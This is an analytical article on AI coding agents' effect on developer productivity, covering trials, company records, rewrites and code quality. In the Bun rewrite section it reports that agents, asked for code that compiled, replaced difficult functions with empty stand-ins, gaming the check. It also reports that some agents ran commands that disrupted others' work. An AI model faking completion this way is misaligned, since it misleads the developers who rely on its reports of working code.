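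Holidays and company-wide deadlines can't explain the difference, because they affect both groups. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who did so in the first week of January may have differed from the rest. To check whether the adopters were already pulling ahead, the researchers ran a placebo test that treated 6 October 2025 as the rollout date. The estimated change was -1.1%, with an interval from -10.6% to 8.6%, so there was no sign of an earlier trend. The test can't rule out another cause that began in January and affected mainly the adopters, such as a busy period for a product that many of them worked on.

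Whether the gain will last is unclear. It fell from 29.4% in February to 20.0% in March and April, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the drop could be noise. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, in which the gain had disappeared by the third month.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes differences in skill, team and role. In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15.0% more pull requests than in their own weeks without one, and in weeks when they used one on five or more days, they merged 50.1% more. The agent may not have caused all of the increase, because an engineer who spends most of a week in planning meetings will probably use an agent less and merge less code, even if the agent has no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues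 treat the pattern as an association.

Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests when they used AI three days a week. The gains were larger for more junior engineers and more senior managers. They were also larger for the newest and the longest-serving employees, although some of the newest were probably still getting faster as they learned the job.

The 24% may understate or overstate how much AI speeds up developers. Microsoft's engineers had already had AI autocomplete and chat for years, as well as an agent inside their editors, so the figure measures only what the command-line agents added. The total effect of AI may be larger. But developers may also have produced more pull requests by making each one smaller or by working longer hours. Multitudes, for example, found that merged pull requests and code submitted outside normal hours both rose. A merged pull request can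 also contain poor code.

All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns GitHub. They disclose this and say it may have influenced their questions and interpretation. Weeks of Copilot CLI use were associated with 24.9% more merged pull requests, compared with 11.4% for Claude Code, which is the result most favorable to Microsoft. The researchers call this surprising because Claude Code had the better reputation among developers. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's way of working better.

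### More code, but few more releases

Gains are larger in measures of coding activity, such as the number of commits. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

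AI tools increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. According to Quartz (2026), the interactive tools increased lines of code by 741%, code submitted for review by 65%, and finished releases by 20%. A company that counts lines could therefore report that its developers had become eight times as productive when they were producing only six releases for every five before.

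Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In the standard economic formula for this, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* start out equally important, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. Raising *A* to 10 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by only 26%, and raising *A* to 1,000 adds almost nothing more. The equal starting weights are illustrative, but the pattern holds for other weights. Once AI does plenty of its part of the work, output depends almost entirely on how much people can decide, check and approve.

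Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no rise in total use. This is weaker evidence about developers' work, because people have limited time to spend on apps, however good they are. The marketplace data also excludes software that companies build for their own staff.

### Did the time savings collapse?

In October 2026, InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reported that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week had fallen from 68% to 26% in a year. The figures come from annual surveys by Atlassian, which sells software for managing team projects. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) puts the later figure at 25%.

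The two surveys differ too much to show that AI became much less useful during a year in which the models improved enormously. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) covered 3,500 people, half of them managers, in March 2025. The 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders. The 2025 question was about the whole working week, including searching for information and writing documentation. Inside IT does not give the wording of the 2026 question, but a question about coding alone would produce lower answers. The cut-off also changed slightly, but this can't explain the fall. The 68% had all saved more than ten hours, while the newer figure also includes people who saved exactly ten, which would raise it.

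The 2025 answers are harder to believe, because developers reported large savings from tools that were making METR's volunteers slower. In that survey, 22% of developers said AI saved them more than 20 hours a week. If we take the middle of each range of answers, the average saving was about 15 hours, or over a third of a 40-hour week.

DX, a company that studies developers' productivity, has found much smaller and steadier savings. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* describes DX's data on 121,000 developers at over 450 companies, who reported saving about four hours a week, roughly the same as in the second quarter of 2025. DX put the average at 3.6 hours in late 2025 and 3.9 in early 2026, with daily users saving 4.72. These are still developers' own estimates, but they show no sign of a collapse in the time saved.

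Most of the drop in Atlassian's figure therefore probably reflects inflated answers in 2025 or differences between the surveys. Some of it could come from a change in what developers compare their work with. A developer who has used AI for two years may no longer have a clear idea of how long a job would take by hand, and may count only the improvement since last year.

In the 2026 survey, 87% of practitioners agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, but only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT presents the other 72% as people who saw more friction, though they probably include some who saw no change. About half said that meetings and searching for information slowed them down. A developer who finishes code sooner can still have to wait for the meeting that decides whether to release it.

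### How much faster, and for whom

Studies of AI and productivity rarely measure the same thing. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures across the research, while a typical study used five. They concluded that AI can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple, universal answer. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 comparable studies of productivity. Nine measured time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. All 14 appeared between 2022 and 2025, so an average of their results would mostly describe tools that few professionals still use.

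The main results become easier to compare when converted to speedups, where 1 means no change:

| Developers | Tools | Measure | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experts on large open-source projects (Becker and colleagues) | Early 2025 | Time per task | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Ten of the same group (METR) | Late 2025 | Time per task | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| 47 new recruits (METR) | Late 2025 | Time per task | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
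| Early adopters at Microsoft (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | Early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 1.24 (1.15–1.34) |
| Developers at many companies (DX) | Early 2026 | Own estimate of hours saved | About 1.1 |
| Technical workers (METR) | Early 2026 | Own estimate of speed | 3 |

The Microsoft figure shows a speedup only if the engineers' hours and the size of their pull requests stayed the same. The DX figure assumes a 40-hour week.

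The most defensible estimate for professionals at established companies in early 2026 is a speedup of 1.1 to 1.5 times over the whole job. The lower end is close to DX's average. The upper end allows for heavy users, the gains that METR's second trial missed, and what Microsoft's engineers had already gained from older AI tools. A value gain in the same range is also plausible, but nobody has measured one except by asking people.

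Gains of this size are consistent with how developers spend their time. Atlassian's 2025 report cites a survey by the research company IDC in which developers spent only 16% of their time writing code. By the earlier formula, eliminating that 16% would make them 1.19 times as fast. To make them three times as fast over the whole job, agents would have to remove two thirds of their working time, including much of the time now spent on design, testing and meetings.

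An expert who knows a large old program well should expect a smaller speedup than average, at least on small repairs. Someone building a small new program, working in an unfamiliar language or translating code that already has thorough tests can expect a much larger one. The evidence for these cases is mainly individual accounts, such as Wellons's four-day version of Quilt and Sumner's 11-day translation of Bun. These accounts make speedups of several times credible, but people usually write about projects that went well. Developers who finish faster may also know less about their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

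Researchers know least about developers who direct many agents at once. These developers are the most likely to refuse to take part in a trial, and the hours they spend on any one task are the hardest to count. Some of them may work several times as fast as before, but a company-wide average would hardly show it.

All these figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Better models should raise the speedup, particularly on long jobs that earlier agents couldn't finish. METR's respondents expected their median value gain to grow from 2 times in March 2026 to 2.5 times a year later. But a developer who spends a quarter of the week in meetings that AI doesn't shorten can't work more than 4 times as fast overall, even if agents do everything else instantly.

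## Could a year's feature be built in two weeks?

The developer on Bluesky who said he had built a year's feature in two weeks was claiming a speedup of 26 times (52 weeks divided by 2). For developers' work as a whole, the evidence from early 2026 supports a speedup of 1.1 to 1.5 times. Both could be right, because a single feature can go much faster than a developer's average work. But the year, unlike the two weeks, is an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

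### What "a year" could mean

Checking the claim requires knowing what the developer built, because a first version for a few users is a much smaller job than one that handles every awkward case. It also requires knowing who would have spent the year on it. If the developer was thinking of a team of four, his two weeks replaced four years of work, and the speedup per person is 104. If he could have spared only one day a week, a year comes to about ten full weeks, and the speedup is about 5. If he worked two 80-hour weeks, he spent 160 hours, against 2,080 in a year of 40-hour weeks, so the speedup in hours would be 13.

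The two weeks might have ended when the program first ran, when colleagues approved it, or when customers had used it for a month without trouble. The total should include time spent on any later repairs. The estimate of a year is more credible if it was in the project plan before the developer started, because the result couldn't have influenced it. Estimates from memory are unreliable, as METR's first trial showed.

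### How much of the year would have to disappear

Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers that split a calculation among several processors, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is the speedup on that share, the total speedup is

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

When *s* is infinite, this becomes the simpler formula from earlier, 1/(1 − *p*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in hardware design, gives the example of making a fifth of a job 20 times as fast. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast, and even infinite speed on that fifth would raise this to 1.25.

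For *S* to reach 26, *p* must be above 96%. In a 52-week project, everything the agent doesn't speed up must then take less than two weeks, because a full two weeks would require the agent to do the other 50 weeks of work instantly. If meetings, decisions and checking take one week, the agent must do the remaining 51 weeks of work in the other week.

Many projects have far more than two weeks of such work. Suppose a year consists of 36 weeks of coding and 16 weeks of deciding what to build, waiting for approval and trying the feature out with users. If an agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3.6 + 16 = 19.6 weeks, a speedup of about 2.7. A developer who thinks only of the coding could honestly report a tenfold speedup.

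Surveys of how developers spend their time suggest similar limits. Microsoft developers in *Time Warp* (2025) spent about 11% of their week coding and 12% on meetings and other communication. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. An agent that eliminated all three would make them 2.1 times as fast. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites research that puts coding at over 60% of working time if it includes activities such as debugging. Eliminating 60% would make developers 2.5 times as fast.

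These are averages over whole working weeks, and someone building one feature alone may have hardly any meetings. Agents can also speed up other stages. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) write that at Microsoft even tenfold faster coding brings only modest gains in delivery, so they are building agents that choose what to improve, review code and deal with faults in live systems. On tasks with a measurable goal, such as a faster database query, they report three times the efficiency of ordinary coding agents. A 26-fold speedup is possible under Amdahl's law, but only if almost all the year's work besides coding also shrinks or was never part of the job.

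### Two weeks to port part of a browser

The best-documented comparable case also dates from early 2026. Ladybird is a new web browser funded by sponsorship from companies and individuals. Its developers wrote it in C++, where mistakes in handling memory can let attackers in, and they wanted a safer language. They tried Swift without success and rejected Rust in 2024, then chose Rust after all. Andreas Kling, the project's founder, describes the first step in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026). He ported part of LibJS, the component that runs JavaScript in web pages. That part reads a program's text, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of LibJS carries out.

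Kling used Claude Code and Codex but directed them closely. He chose which parts to port and in what order, set the style of the Rust code, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards he had different models search the code for mistakes and bad patterns, and repeated this several times.

From the start, he required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. A Rust version that ran every web page correctly but generated different bytecode would have failed. This rule makes the code less elegant, because the new version has to copy even the old one's way of storing temporary values. But it makes checking much easier, because a computer can find any difference without anyone having to work out what the JavaScript program is supposed to do.

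Kling ran 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and found nothing that the port had broken. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script the pages loaded. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling wrote that doing it by hand would have taken him "multiple months".

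If that means three to six months, the speedup was between 6.5 and 13 times. Kling gave his estimate after the work was done, and it is vague, but he knows the code well and doesn't sell either agent. The team also kept the port, making it the default on all platforms in February and deleting the old version, roughly 20,000 lines of C++, in March (Ladybird, 2026). The new code still read like translated C++, and Kling left the tidying for later, so the two weeks don't cover all the work he wanted done.

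### Why a new feature is harder to check

The C++ version already contained years of decisions about how to handle JavaScript, and Kling's agents only had to reproduce them. A new feature, such as letting the online shop's customers split a bill between two cards, has no such reference, so it is harder to check. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) suggests that this explains much of the disagreement among studies of coding assistants, which tend to find gains where checking is easy and losses where it is hard.

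Developers can sometimes build a reference to check a new feature against. When Ladybird gained undo and redo in July 2026, no standard specified how many keystrokes a single undo should remove. According to Ladybird, the team ran a very large editing test in other browsers and used the recorded results as the expected answers. This worked because other browsers already had the feature.

### A year's rewrite in 11 days

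*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the only detailed account of a speedup larger than the one claimed on Bluesky. One engineer used AI to translate Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the translation was 33 times faster in calendar time and about 100 times faster in engineers' time. But Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which the developers on Bluesky didn't have in early 2026.

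Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had Claude write up the results as a guide. He then tried the method on three files before running as many as 64 agents on the rest. Each piece of code an agent wrote was reviewed by two other agents.

The agents shared working copies of the project, and within minutes some ran commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. None of the code worked when the agents first wrote it. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and after those were gone, 972 test files still failed in the first full run, though that number fell to 23 two days later.

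Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines when they had missed so many in the old code. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read a lot of the code himself. But Kelley is right that the tests had gaps. Every test passed, and the rewrite still broke at least 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has since fixed. One fault arose because Rust removes certain checks from the finished program, and one of those checks contained an operation that Bun needed. Still, that is a small number of faults for a program of this size, and tests that miss old bugs can confirm that a new version behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. Kelley had not expected the technology to be good enough for the rewrite, but he acknowledged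 that Sumner "did it".

The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the code. Willison noted that the first stable release came more than two months later. Counting the time until that release reduces the calendar speedup from 33 to less than 5. This probably understates the speedup, because the team added many features before the release and a rewrite by hand would also have needed finishing work.

The estimate of a year may be too low. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes how rewrites by hand usually go. A team estimates nine months, but the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy, and the work can take over two years. Gergely thinks other teams could repeat Sumner's success if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a large budget for AI.

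### One engineer instead of four

In ordinary companies, the time a feature takes depends heavily on other people. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, to let people without an account sign documents digitally. The bank had planned for four engineers to work on it for 18 weeks. In August and September 2025, one engineer with four AI agents delivered it in nine weeks, half the planned calendar time and an eighth of the planned engineers' time.

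The plan may have been generous, though. On earlier projects, the four engineers had delivered four or five features every 12 weeks. At that pace, the five features in this project would have taken them 12 to 15 weeks, which reduces the calendar speedup to between 1.3 and 1.7. The bank also scores the complexity of its projects, and the hours of work per point fell from 8.93 to 2.2, a factor of about four. (The paper calls this a 51% reduction, but its figures imply 75%.)

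Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the gain to having fewer people to coordinate, and less of it to faster coding. Questions that used to need a meeting between several specialists now took the engineer and an agent a few minutes. The bank's lead time, the time a piece of work takes to get through the whole process, stayed between 15 and 20 days even as the engineer got more done. The likely reasons were the bank's schedule for final testing, its accessibility checks and handoffs to other teams. With delays like these, hardly any feature could reach customers within two weeks, however quickly an agent wrote it.

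This is one project, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. The engineer had over eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems. The paper concludes that the engineer's knowledge and the quality of the written specifications limited the project more than the models did. The models have also improved a great deal since September 2025.

### A new product, and a year's work in an hour

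*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex, had Codex write every line of a new product. The team started with an empty project in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. At that rate, a feature that takes a year by hand would take about five weeks.

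Progress was slower than the team expected at first because the agents lacked the necessary tools and background. Later, the engineers' capacity to test the product limited progress, and for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. The estimate also depends on how much code the team would have written by hand. People would probably have built the same product with fewer than a million lines, so the time it would take to type the unneeded code shouldn't count as time saved.

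In January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote that Claude Code had generated in an hour what her team had built over the previous year. Taken literally, that is about 2,000 times faster, and it sounds like an even stronger claim than the one on Bluesky. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team …* (2026) recounts the explanation she soon gave. Google had built several versions of the system, each with drawbacks, and none was clearly the best. Dogan gave the agent a three-paragraph description based on the ideas that had survived, and it produced what she called a "toy version", a useful starting point that was not ready for real use.

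In the original post, which Willison quoted, Dogan had already mentioned that "not everyone is aligned" at Google about how to build the system. Her team spent part of its year trying out designs and disagreeing about them, which the agent did not do in its hour. Dogan still thought the quality was surprisingly good. She argued that someone who has spent years learning what to build can now build it again very quickly.

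### What METR found in its own transcripts

METR tried to estimate time savings without relying on developers' memories by analysing 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

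METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much AI raised the staff's productivity. The figures cover only work that staff chose to do with Claude Code, which leaves out meetings and tasks they thought the agent would do badly. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. Employees also tend to specialise, so without AI they would have done many of these tasks faster than the typical engineer assumed in the model's estimates.

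The model's estimates were also rough. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that the model was usually within a factor of two or three, but mostly too high. When several staff members estimated their own time savings over a few days, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

The person with the 13-fold saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's method raises the measured saving for people who work this way, because an hour in which agents work alone adds nothing to the person's measured time if they type no messages. The Bluesky developer's two weeks probably include the time he spent waiting. Even so, the highest average saving at METR was half of what he claimed for his feature.

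### How such estimates go wrong

Developers give agents the jobs that suit agents, and are more likely to post about the results that amaze them. If one feature in 500 is built 26 times as fast as usual, 10,000 developers who each finish a few features a year will produce dozens of true stories like the one on Bluesky, and readers won't hear about the other features.

A developer may also measure the time saved on a feature that nobody would have built by hand. Sumner wrote of spending a year on the Bun rewrite, "We never would've done that." One METR staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that about 47% of the estimated hours were for work they would not have done without AI. Suppose the Bluesky feature was worth five weeks of ordinary work to the developer's employer. It would then be well worth building in two weeks, but not in a year. The developer would still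 have built it 26 times faster, but those two weeks would have produced 2.5 times the value of two ordinary weeks.

Delays within an organisation can also inflate the estimate. If the last similar feature took a year because two departments argued for eight months, an agent did not save those eight months. But a developer who can build a working version with an agent in a weekend may end the argument sooner, in which case the agent did save some of that time.

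Other errors make the speedup look too small. Software projects often take longer than planned, so work that a developer thinks would take a year might take two. The two weeks may include time spent learning to use the agent, which the developer won't have to repeat, or working on other projects while the agent ran. METR thinks it may have underestimated AI's benefit in its randomised trials because developers worked on one task at a time.

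Any error in the one-year estimate changes the speedup in proportion. If the developer's guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true speedup could be from about 9 to 78 times. Overestimates are probably more common among claims that attract attention. When METR looked into seven people who had reported enormous gains in the value of their work, it could not confirm any of the gains.

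### When the claim is plausible

The projects differ in what people built and in how they estimated the time by hand:

| Project | Time with AI | Estimate without AI | Calendar speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature described on Bluesky | 2 weeks | 1 year | 26 |
| Port of part of LibJS (Kling) | 2 weeks | "Multiple months" | 6.5–13, if 3–6 months |
| Rewrite of Bun (Sumner) | 11 days to merge | 1 year, three engineers | 33 |
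| Signature system at a bank (Vilas Boas and colleagues) | 9 weeks | 18 weeks, four engineers | 2 |
| New product at OpenAI (Lopopolo) | 5 months | Ten times as long | 10 |

A 26-fold speedup is plausible if the feature closely resembled something that already existed, automatic tests could check it, and the developer knew the program well and needed nobody's approval. Kling worked under nearly those conditions, in the same months and probably with similar tools, and by his own estimate his speedup was at most about half as large. So the most likely explanation is that the Bluesky developer did finish in two weeks, but the year was a loose guess or included a lot of time he would not have spent coding. A true 26-fold speedup would be less surprising with the models of late 2026, at least for a translation like Sumner's. It would still be very hard to believe for a new payment feature at a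 bank, where people have to agree on the rules and review the code before any customer uses it.

Even if the claim is exactly right, we can infer little from it about average work. Suppose the developer spends the other 50 weeks of his year on ordinary tasks, with a speedup of 1.2. In those weeks he does what would have taken 60 weeks by hand, and the feature adds another 52, so he does 112 weeks' work in 52, a speedup of about 2.2 for the year. If he is the only one of his company's 100 developers with such a feature, and the others all have a speedup of 1.2, the average rises from 1.20 to 1.21.

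## Whether review and code quality keep up

A team that merges more code has to either check more code or accept some that nobody has checked. One company that set out to double its output did both. Its records also show how hard it is to tell whether code is getting worse.

### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code and encouraged experiments, so AI had an unusually good chance of succeeding there.

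*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, so the company reached its target two months early. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and was higher the more they had used it.

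The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers under pressure to merge more pull requests weren't just splitting their work into smaller ones. They were also active on one more day a month, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased faster than other work, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the target, but they don't show how valuable the extra code was.

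Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19.

### Why 2.09 shrinks to 1.46

Early adopters of AI were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it, so simply comparing users with non-users would attribute this existing difference to AI. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with that developer's own past output, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

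Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 42 after adopting AI, which is 2.1 times as many. Over the same period, colleagues who still don't use AI go from 20 to 29, or 1.45 times as many, perhaps because the company is preparing a big release. AI has then multiplied the developer's monthly pull requests by 2.1/1.45, or about 1.45.

The main estimate by this method is a multiplier of 1.46. The rest of the company's increase occurred among both users and non-users, mostly in early 2026. That shared increase may be unrelated to AI, or it may have come from AI that helped everyone, such as automated reviewers or tools missing from the company's logs. AI therefore multiplied the company's output by about 1.5 to 2.09, depending on how much of the shared increase it caused.

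Even 1.46 is well above the 24% gain that researchers measured at Microsoft. The Microsoft estimate is also uncertain, because by 2026 hardly anyone there worked without AI, which left few people to compare with. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of that difference may exist because people who have more code to write also use AI more.

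### New code and old code

The company's oldest program dates from 2012 and is written in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories (separately stored projects) created since 2022. The estimated gain in older repositories was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

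Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI raises productivity on new code but raises it less, or even lowers it, on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement among productivity studies. The company's records are consistent with a smaller gain on mature code but show no loss. The reason for the smaller gain is unclear from these records, because the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which models may handle better. METR did find a loss in its first trial, though with the weaker tools of early 2025.

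The age of the code also matters for quality. If AI mostly speeds up work on new programs, companies will add code faster than they improve their existing code.

### Who read the extra code

With more developers and more output from each, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

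Human reviews also became thinner. A reviewer can comment on the code or approve it without a word. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages mean roughly the following for every 100 pull requests before the target:

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
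| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were still commenting on more code than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of how much code they could read carefully, though a silent approval isn't proof of carelessness, since a small, correct change may not need a comment.

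Changes that people examined closely also took longer. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered faster because more changes skipped this kind of review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

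Handing reviews to software may be reasonable, since an automated reviewer doesn't get tired and may check a change more closely than a colleague with 20 more to review. Whether it was a good decision depends on what happened to the code after merging.

### Why few reversals is weak evidence

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which restores the code to its earlier state. Reverts stayed roughly flat as a share of all pull requests at the company, declining slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference seems to reflect busier developers rather than worse code.

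This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence against slower damage, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find that undoing it is safe. In the earlier example of the mall that billed its empty units, nobody would have reverted anything for months. By then other changes might have depended on the faulty one, and the team would have written a repair instead.

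Code can get worse without any single faulty change that developers could undo. If 50 pull requests each make a function slightly harder to follow, all 50 may work perfectly, and the problem shows up only when the next one takes a day instead of an hour.

The measure also depends on people's attention to the code, which was becoming scarce. When fewer people read the code, fewer notice reasons to revert it. At the usage levels of April 2026, each developer's reversals were up 1.4 times and all their pull requests 1.8 times, so the share reverted fell, but the company's customers could still have met more faulty changes than before. He and colleagues had no data on outages, or on how long later changes took, so they don't rule out a decline in quality.

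### Agents in open-source projects

For *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), three of the same researchers examined the code of public projects. They dated each project's adoption of coding agents to the month of its first pull request from one. They matched each adopting project with up to three that used the same language and had developed similarly until then, but had not adopted agents. They then compared how the two groups changed. Every adopting project had at least ten pull requests from agents, so these projects used agents more than the typical popular project did in 2025.

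The researchers separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already showed traces of AI editors such as Cursor. To measure quality, they used SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It issues warnings about suspicious patterns and calculates cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Nested conditions and loops raise the score.

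| Average change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the first group, the number of commits roughly doubled in the month of adoption and then settled at a smaller gain. In the second group, which already used AI editors, commits rose briefly but the gain faded within months. Complexity rose in both groups, so the second ended up with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code in each project, so more code alone shouldn't explain the added complexity.

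The result for the second group is less certain. This group had only 73 comparison projects, which is one reason the 19% rise in warnings could be due to chance. Code complexity in these projects was also already elevated two months before they first used an agent, and an agent can't have caused that. The projects may have been growing more complicated for other reasons, such as an ambitious new version that also made their developers want help. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the design.

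The study also covered agents from 2025, mostly adopted between April and July. A complexity score only predicts trouble with changing the code, and nobody in the study tried to change it afterwards.

### Bugs and incidents

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams for *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long, there were 54% more bugs per developer, and teams had 58% more incidents (failures in live systems) per month. Teams also merged 31% more pull requests without any review, human or automated.

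Faros also reported that incidents per pull request rose by 243%, but its other figures imply a much smaller rise. If incidents rose by 58% and each developer merged 16% more pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, assuming the number of developers stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different sets of companies, since Faros accepted any measure that at least six companies supplied. The figures for bugs are much more consistent. The same calculation turns a 54% rise in bugs per developer into a rise of about 33% per pull request, close to the 29% that Faros found. An increase in bugs of about a third per pull request is therefore more believable than a tripling of incidents.

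Even that increase may come partly from larger pull requests. The average pull request was 51% larger in the high-use quarters, so bugs per line of changed code may not have risen at all. But the total number of bugs still went up, which matters to reviewers and customers.

Unlike the two academic studies, Faros' analysis had no comparison group. A team's quarters of high AI use usually came after its quarters of low use, so anything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs or better recording of incidents, can look like an effect of AI. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a measure that AI left unchanged wouldn't appear in the report. Faros sells ways to find such problems, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the findings apply to organisations on its own platform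 and may not hold elsewhere.

Faros found that code churn, which it defines as lines deleted divided by lines added, rose by 861%. That could mean developers were throwing away bad AI-written code soon after merging it, or equally that they were replacing old code they had never had time to fix. Faros says it can't tell which from its data.

The Faros analysis dates from March 2026, and some signs have improved since then. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code changes, reported on more than 22 million automated runs from August in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). The share of runs that succeeded on the main version of the code was at a five-year low at the start of the year but had recovered by August, and teams were repairing breakages sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering faster, because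 they were starting more work than they could finish. The recovery is some evidence against a rapid decline in code quality, although a successful run shows only that the code built and passed its tests.

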